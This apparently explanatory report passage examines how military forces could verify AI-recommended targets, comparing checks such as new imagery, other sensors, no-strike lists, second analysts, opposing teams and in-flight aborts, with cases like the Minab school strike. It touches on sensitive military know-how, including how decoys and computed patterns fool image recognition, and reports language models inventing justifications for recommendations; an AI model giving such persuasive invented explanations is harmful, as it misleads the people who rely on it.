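International talks are less likely to settle how people should review software's recommendations, because they concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a growing number want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even a strong clause on automation bias among the weapons' operators would not cover an analyst approving a list of names, unless governments widened its scope.

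### Which rules name a check

| Rule | Status | Covers software that recommends targets? | What it requires before a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Treaty, and probably custom | Yes, as part of any attack | Everything feasible; no particular check |
| American no-strike and damage instruction (2015) | Since replaced by a newer edition | Yes, as part of any attack | Comparison with the latest no-strike list; recent images for the damage estimate |
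| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Policy, under revision | No | Appropriate human judgement |
| Senate draft, section 1647 | Bill | Yes | Human supervision and power to intervene; no particular check of the target |
| House draft, section 1524 | Bill | Yes | Nothing directly; the Pentagon would write the policy |
| Gillibrand's bill | Bill | Yes, for the uses it covers | Further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs |

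The 2015 instruction and Gillibrand's bill contain the most specific checks, but the Minab record could have passed both sets. The school may not have been on the no-strike list, and an entry recorded without qualification in an official database doesn't look uncertain or anomalous.

A rule aimed at that error would be easy to write for planned targets. For example, nobody could strike a building until a named officer had examined a recent image and recorded what people use the building for. The rule would be useless for an incoming missile, and staff might start filling in the record without thinking. But an investigator could tell from the file within minutes whether anyone had made the check, which is much easier than deciding whether a whole command did everything feasible.

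## Independent checks compared

A force can test a target classification by looking at a recent image, using a different kind of sensor, asking for an identification signal, searching lists and public records, watching the target for longer, getting a second opinion, or looking again while the weapon is in flight.

Better checks could prevent a lot of civilian harm, but far from all of it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Even a perfect check of every label would not have prevented the rest, which had other causes.

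### New images and other sensors

To compare two images of a compound, software first lines them up so that the same corner falls on the same pixel, then corrects for differences in light. It measures how much each small area has changed, ignores changes below a threshold and shows an analyst the rest. Shadows make thin new walls easier to find. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a wall one pixel wide and two metres high casts a shadow about seven pixels wide when the sun stands at 45 degrees.

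Shadows, new roofs, parked lorries and trees in leaf also cause false alarms. Over ten years most compounds will change in some visible way. If the software flagged 400 of 1,000 planned targets and an analyst spent 20 minutes on each, the review would take 133 hours. A higher threshold would shorten the review but might leave the wall unflagged. The comparison also finds nothing if new users move in without altering the outside, as a clinic on one floor of an office block might. The computing takes seconds, but getting the new image takes minutes if a drone is overhead and days if cloud covers the site.

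A second sensor that measures a different physical property is the best quick check against decoys. An ordinary camera records reflected light, a thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, and a radar records echoes that depend on an object's shape and material. A well-painted wooden launcher looks real in a camera image, but it has no warm engine and returns a weaker radar echo than a steel one would. A printed pattern computed to confuse a colour camera should have little effect on radar. The check takes seconds if both sensors are on the same aircraft, and perhaps hours if staff have to wait for a radar satellite.

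The enemy can add heaters and reflectors to decoys, as some decoy makers already do, but that makes each one more expensive and harder to build well. A real launcher that has stood still since yesterday may be as cold as a wooden copy, so a force that tests its thermal cameras only on vehicles with running engines will discard real targets. None of these sensors helps much in identifying how a building is used, since a school and a headquarters may both be warm concrete blocks.

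Intercepted signals can give staff more evidence of how an object is being used. A radio message about loading a missile supports the label "launcher" with evidence that no picture can provide. Finding such a message may take minutes if someone is already listening, and days if not. But crews can keep radio silence, and an enemy can put a transmitter beside a decoy. A phone signal shows where the phone is but doesn't identify who is carrying it.

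### Identification signals and emblems

An encrypted reply from a friendly aircraft takes seconds to obtain and is hard to fake. The lack of a reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because the equipment that sends the query or the equipment that answers it may have failed.

The emblems painted on the roofs and doors of ambulances, hospitals and aid convoys are a simpler equivalent. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that targeting algorithms fail to recognise protected emblems. The recent strikes it mentions include Israel's April 2024 attack on a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen. A detector trained only to find military vehicles may well label a marked ambulance "lorry", because it has no class for the emblem. Adding one should be fairly easy, since the emblems are simple and standardised.

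Checking for a protective emblem would help most with drones that fly low in daylight. A one-metre cross on an ambulance roof is only about three pixels wide at 30-centimetre resolution, and an ordinary camera won't show it at night. An enemy can also paint a cross on a lorry full of ammunition. As with aircraft that send no signal, a missing emblem is weak evidence that a target is military, because most civilian cars and houses carry none.

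### No-strike lists and public records

Staff can search a no-strike list in seconds and read the results in minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that Palantir sells for this, the Collateral Concern Check Framework. The software searches the no-strike list, and any other data sets the command chooses, for entries within a circle around a proposed target. The command also sets the radius and the number of times staff must repeat the check before a strike.

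The search radius affects both how many warnings staff receive and which sites the check misses. In a town with ten listed civilian sites per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 200 metres contains one or two of them on average. At 500 metres it contains about eight, and staff who get eight warnings for every target will soon stop reading them. But a 200-metre search misses a hospital whose coordinates are wrong by 300 metres. A school next to the target raises the damage estimate, whereas a school at the target's own coordinates may mean that the classification is wrong, so staff have to treat the two matches differently.

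Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the list can be out of date but gives no error rate. A force could estimate one by taking 200 schools from a country's public register and looking for them on the list. If it finds 170, the list covers about 85% of registered schools, give or take five points. Coverage of unregistered schools is probably worse. This test is better than rechecking existing entries, which would never reveal a missing school.

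Arnav Jagasia, a Palantir engineer, told the magazine that much of the information about civilians is in reports, photographs and videos from journalists and aid workers, which staff can't review by hand fast enough to keep up with targeting. The company also suggests adding location data from mobile phones. This could reveal a busy market, but it would undercount the people in a primary school, where few children carry phones. Public records also have gaps. Maps of rural areas can lack detail, a government may shut down the internet, and a family's house is seldom listed under the family's name.

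### Watching for longer

Hours of video add to a single image of a site by showing what people do there. The video can show children arriving at a school in the morning, a plywood decoy launcher that nobody fuels, or a lorry carrying pipes to a building site. The Pentagon's former civilian-harm programme, which the Trump administration ended in 2025, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and a deeper analysis of risks before an attack, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

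Movement can also help reveal some image recognition failures. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight Marines got past a system trained to detect them. Crootof recounts that some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. A person watching the video would presumably have noticed that the supposed tree was moving.

Observation takes a lot of time, though. Watching 1,000 sites for eight hours each takes 8,000 hours, or 20 days for 20 drones that each spend 20 hours a day over a site. A force therefore has to reserve the method for doubtful sites and for people, whose status is hard to check any other way. Observation can also mislead, since a school looks empty during the holidays, and a mobile target may leave before the observers decide.

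Longer observation also gives a mistaken observer more to misread. The ten people killed in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 included an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. Crootof attributes that strike, and the 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts in line with what one already believes. Almost anything a suspect carries can look like explosives, so a sensible precaution would be to write down beforehand what would count against the label, such as children at the gate or the absence of guards.

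### A second analyst, a second model and an opposing team

A second analyst can catch a misread image in about 20 minutes. The check is independent only if the analyst never learns what the machine decided, even after giving an answer, so someone else has to compare the two answers.

Asking "What is this place, and who uses it?" invites a different answer from "Is this a missile store?", but an analyst still knows that anything in the queue is probably a suspected target. To counter this, supervisors could mix in one ordinary site for every two candidates. That would be a large increase in work, from 1,000 reviews to 1,500 and from 333 hours to 500, and a good decoy or an old image will still mislead both analysts.

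A second model costs almost nothing to run and answers in seconds. It removes some chance misreadings but may make many of the same mistakes as the first, so a force may gain more by giving it a different job. If one model looks for launchers, another could look for signs of civilians, such as playgrounds, ambulances and washing lines. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir's Target Workbench has a similar feature, which marks civilians that its AI detects and has users confirm or reject the marks.

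The slowest check is review by a separate team whose job is to argue that the classification is wrong. The team looks for the best innocent explanation of the evidence and identifies what further evidence would settle the question. For example, a program might give a man a high score because he shares contacts and addresses with a militant. A reviewer who asks only whether the file looks suspicious will probably say yes. The team might suggest that the man is the militant's brother, and that only a source who knows what he does all day could tell whether he is a militant himself.

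If three people spend two hours on each target, 1,000 targets take 6,000 hours of work, so the team can examine only a selection, such as every building whose entry is more than five years old. The team will achieve little if it sees only the original file or if commanders may ignore it, so it needs the power to hold a target until somebody has obtained the missing evidence. Software might do part of the work. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA that is meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. Such software could find a gap in an argument but might not flag a well-argued file that rests on a seven-year-old photograph.

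### A last look after launch

A last look before impact is the only check that can catch civilians who arrive after the commander has approved the strike, and it may also reveal a decoy that looked real from farther away. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes 45 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, which gives an observer time to report children at the target. The report can prevent the strike only if the missile can receive an order to turn away and planners have chosen somewhere harmless for it to crash. With a small drone, the operator may have only seconds.

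A human check after launch depends on a working connection. ARI points out that nobody can recall the weapon when communications fail, which is also when forces have the strongest operational reason to use autonomous weapons. A missile aimed at coordinates may also have no camera for anyone to look through. Ukrainian drone maker Ihor Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge of the Minab strike, told reporters that it was "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates", according to Air Force Times.

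The power to stop an attack also offers little protection if the system fires unless someone intervenes in time. After the loss of the Tornado in 2003, the Army had Patriot crews keep their launchers on standby so that an engagement would require a deliberate human step. According to ARI, a tactical director then ordered launchers to "ready" status, intending only to prepare them, but the change automatically triggered the second friendly-fire engagement. An abort procedure should ensure that the system does not attack if the operator is confused or does not respond.

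### Matching the check to the error

The times below are estimates for a force that already has the staff and equipment in place.

| Check | Errors it catches best | What defeats it | Time | Possible before operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image compared with an old one | Changes of use that alter the site | Wrong baseline, unchanged exterior, cloud | Seconds to compare; minutes to days for the image | Yes, for fixed sites |
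| Different kind of sensor | Decoys, printed patterns | Heaters, reflectors, cold engines | Seconds on the same aircraft; otherwise hours | Partly |
| Identification signal or emblem | Friendly aircraft, marked ambulances and hospitals | Faults, missing codes, misuse | Seconds | Only tests of the equipment |
| No-strike list and public records | Schools and hospitals that someone has recorded | Missing entries, wrong coordinates | Seconds to search; minutes to read | Yes |
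| Prolonged observation | Changes of use, static decoys, misread behaviour | Confirmation bias, holidays, a target that leaves | Hours to days | Yes, for fixed sites |
| Second analyst without the machine's answer | Misread images | Good decoys, the same old evidence | About 20 minutes | Yes |
| Second model | Chance misreadings | Shared training data, decoys, old records | Seconds | Yes |
| Opposing team | Overlooked innocent explanations | The same file, lack of authority | Hours | Yes |
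| Last look with power to abort | New arrivals, plainly wrong objects | Jamming, no camera, too little time | Seconds to minutes | No |

For the documented cases, the most and least useful checks would probably have been these.

| Case | More useful | Of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado ZG710 | An IFF test after take-off | Another challenge to the same silent transponder |
| Iran Air Flight 655 | A second officer reading the altitude | More calls on a channel the pilot probably did not hear |
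| Flight PS752 | Comparing an earlier airliner's known and displayed positions | A second operator at the same screen |
| USS Gettysburg | Testing the ship's IFF before the shift | Another challenge through the same equipment |
| Vehicle at Barisha | Longer observation of the car and its occupants | A more accurate vehicle detector |
| Lavender's suspects | A human source that the score did not use | Rereading the same phone data |
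| School in Minab | A web search by location, or a recent image | A second model reading the same database |
| Wooden HIMARS | Thermal or radar images, or a longer look | A search of maps and no-strike lists |
| Computed patterns | A person examining the whole picture | A closely related model |

A check that catches one kind of error can be useless against another. A public map that shows a school at coordinates listed as a naval base would expose the outdated entry, but it would not show a plywood decoy launcher set up the night before. A thermal camera might expose the decoy but not the outdated entry. Neither would help much if a program had wrongly scored a man as a militant, because the map shows only his street and the camera shows only that someone is home. A rule that requires "two independent sources" is therefore too vague unless it specifies which error the second source must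 be able to reveal.

### Software as the checker

The main argument for using AI to verify targets is that it can search far more material than staff can. Suppose each of 1,000 planned targets has 50 related documents and images scattered across several databases. At one minute each, people would need 833 hours to review them. Software could search them much faster and show an analyst only what conflicts with the label, such as a note containing the word "school". Such a search should find the analyst's 2019 note about Minab, if the software has access to the tool where the note was stored. Van Roo argues in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* that refusing to measure whether AI can prevent mistaken strikes also leads to deaths, because people die when intelligence is stale and too few analysts check too many targets.

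Central Command has adopted this approach since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, says that the command made dozens of changes to the software with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The command has also added more open sources and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes address the error at Minab quite directly, but the article doesn't report how many wrong entries the new version has found or missed.

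Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst drops a school from one target list but nobody changes the Defense Intelligence Agency's record, the next staff to use that record will start with the same mistake. A second pass by Maven is an independent check only if it uses new evidence, such as a school's website. If the software proposes a target from a database entry and then reassesses it with the same entry, the error can go undetected both times. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns more generally that AI systems can amplify existing failures and build them into the institution.

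Someone other than the supplier should measure how well the software finds mistakes in target lists. Palantir now has a commercial reason to stress the benefits. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's focus on civilian protection as anticipating a challenge in a divided Washington. The test would not be difficult to set up. Evaluators could take old target lists in which staff later found mistakes, give the software only the data available at the time, and count how many mistakes and how many correct entries it flags. The Somalia figures can't replace this test, because Maven's early detectors were meant to find targets, not check records.

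People also have to review the targets that the software flags. If it flags 100 of 1,000 targets, reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes 33 hours, which is half a day for a team of ten and more than four days for one person. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that Pentagon investigators listed both staffing cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes of the Minab strike. If that is right, a force that buys an AI checker and then dismisses the people who would act on its flags may recreate both problems.

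Probasco and colleagues warn that language models invent justifications for what they recommend, and cite research showing that such explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A checker should therefore show the conflicting document and its date instead of a written explanation. When it finds no conflict, reporting only "no anomalies" would give an officer a reason to stop looking. It should instead list what it searched, for example "two databases, newest image 2019", so that the officer can see that the imagery is old and order a new image.

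### Checks before operations begin

Staff can do most checks on fixed sites in peacetime, when they have months instead of minutes. They can compare images, search public records, observe doubtful sites and have an opposing team challenge the oldest entries. They can also measure how often two models make the same mistakes, test IFF equipment and align radars using airliners whose positions they know.

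Checks on listed buildings lose value with time. If 2% of the buildings change use each year (an invented rate), about 132 entries in a list of 1,000 will be wrong after seven years without a check, compared with about two after a month. Giving each verification an expiry date would catch many of these errors with little effort, because a building would leave the strike list on that date until somebody checked it again.

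Some facts are available only just before a strike, such as whether a particular man is at home, whether an approaching aircraft answers a challenge, or what a newly found lorry is carrying. Staff will have time to check these only if they have already finished verifying the buildings. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the more than 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. torre.news' *Probe finds US fault in deadly Iran school strike*, relaying The New York Times, reports that investigators said layers of review can break down early in a conflict, when staff process large numbers of targets under time pressure. A force that has verified 400 buildings by the first morning could begin with those.

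Commanders can object to slow procedures. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve, partly because some strikes required complete certainty of no collateral damage. His complaint concerns authorisation more than verification, and a long approval can undermine verification. If nobody takes a new image during the 45 days, the evidence is 45 days older when the aircraft takes off.

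### When no check can be completed

Sometimes a commander has an unverified label and no time to test it. The choice then depends on how likely the label is to be right and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the target is real, L the lives that holding fire would cost on average if it is real, and W the lives that a strike would cost if it is not. Firing costs fewer lives on average when

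p > W / (W + L)

Suppose a ship's crew sees what may be a missile that would kill 20 sailors. If the only other possibility is a friendly jet with two people aboard, firing is the better choice when the chance of a missile is above 2/22, or 9%. If the other possibility is an airliner with 180 people aboard, the chance has to exceed 180/200, or 90%. If a supposed barracks may be a school with 150 pupils, and delaying the strike by a day would lead to one death on average, the chance that it is a barracks has to exceed 99%.

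No crew can work this out in a minute. The law is also stricter than a count of lives, since it presumes that a person or school is civilian when there is doubt. But the formula shows why a missile and a building need different defaults. Waiting a day to strike a building usually does little harm, so L is small and the required certainty is high.

The argument for holding fire is strongest there. Nobody can undo a strike on a school, but a real barracks will probably still be standing the next day. Restraint may also be less of a military disadvantage than commanders expect. Crootof reports that American special operations missions in Afghanistan succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often, although better intelligence could explain both changes. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

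Restraint is sometimes possible even under fire. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, was escorting an Army convoy when it was attacked from four directions in an Afghan town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings in self-defence, but he and his wingman chose not to because they feared killing civilians nearby. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. However, Cantwell could see that the attack was not destroying vehicles or killing soldiers. If it had been, waiting might have been the wrong decision, so his story supports giving trained people discretion more than a ban.

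If a blanket rule bars crews from firing without a completed check, even in self-defence, some will die because a transponder failed or a radio link was down. An enemy who learned of the rule could jam the check and then attack. Deptula adds that delay lets dangerous people escape. He says restrictive rules made American forces miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that, and the same argument would justify almost any strike on a senior commander.

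He also doubts that tools built for counterinsurgency would suit a war with China, in which he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He is probably right about an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, since warships are fairly easy to recognise and few civilians would be among them, but ports and bridges are different. A Pentagon official told the magazine that speed greatly increases the risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could divert some weapons onto them.

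Defaults that follow from these arguments might look like this:

- For a building, or a person at home who is not attacking anyone, the force holds fire and moves the target to a later list.
- For a moving object that is not attacking anyone, the crew keeps tracking it. A commander who wants to strike sooner records why waiting would be more dangerous.
- For an aircraft or missile closing on a crew, the crew may fire after the checks that take seconds, such as reading its height and asking another unit what it sees.
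- For a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, the attack stops unless a person verified the target beforehand and the situation around it is unlikely to have changed.

ARI's five-second minimum makes a similar exception for urgent defence, and commanders who waived it in other cases would have to notify Congress. Any such exception could be stretched to other cases, because a commander can describe almost any delay as a threat to his troops. Limiting it to attacks already under way would reduce that risk. Verification protects people near the target least during such attacks, so their safety depends on earlier decisions, such as closing the airspace or giving returning jets a safe corridor.

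A force also needs a rule for what to do after a serious mistake. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that the Pentagon is entrenching systems that leave people less time to deliberate before using force. Pausing a whole campaign would give investigators time to find the cause of a mistake, but it would be hard for commanders whose troops are under attack. A narrower rule could suspend only strikes on targets that rest on the same kind of evidence. For example, after a strike on a school that a database listed as a naval building, the force would not strike any other building known only from that database until someone had looked at a recent picture of it.
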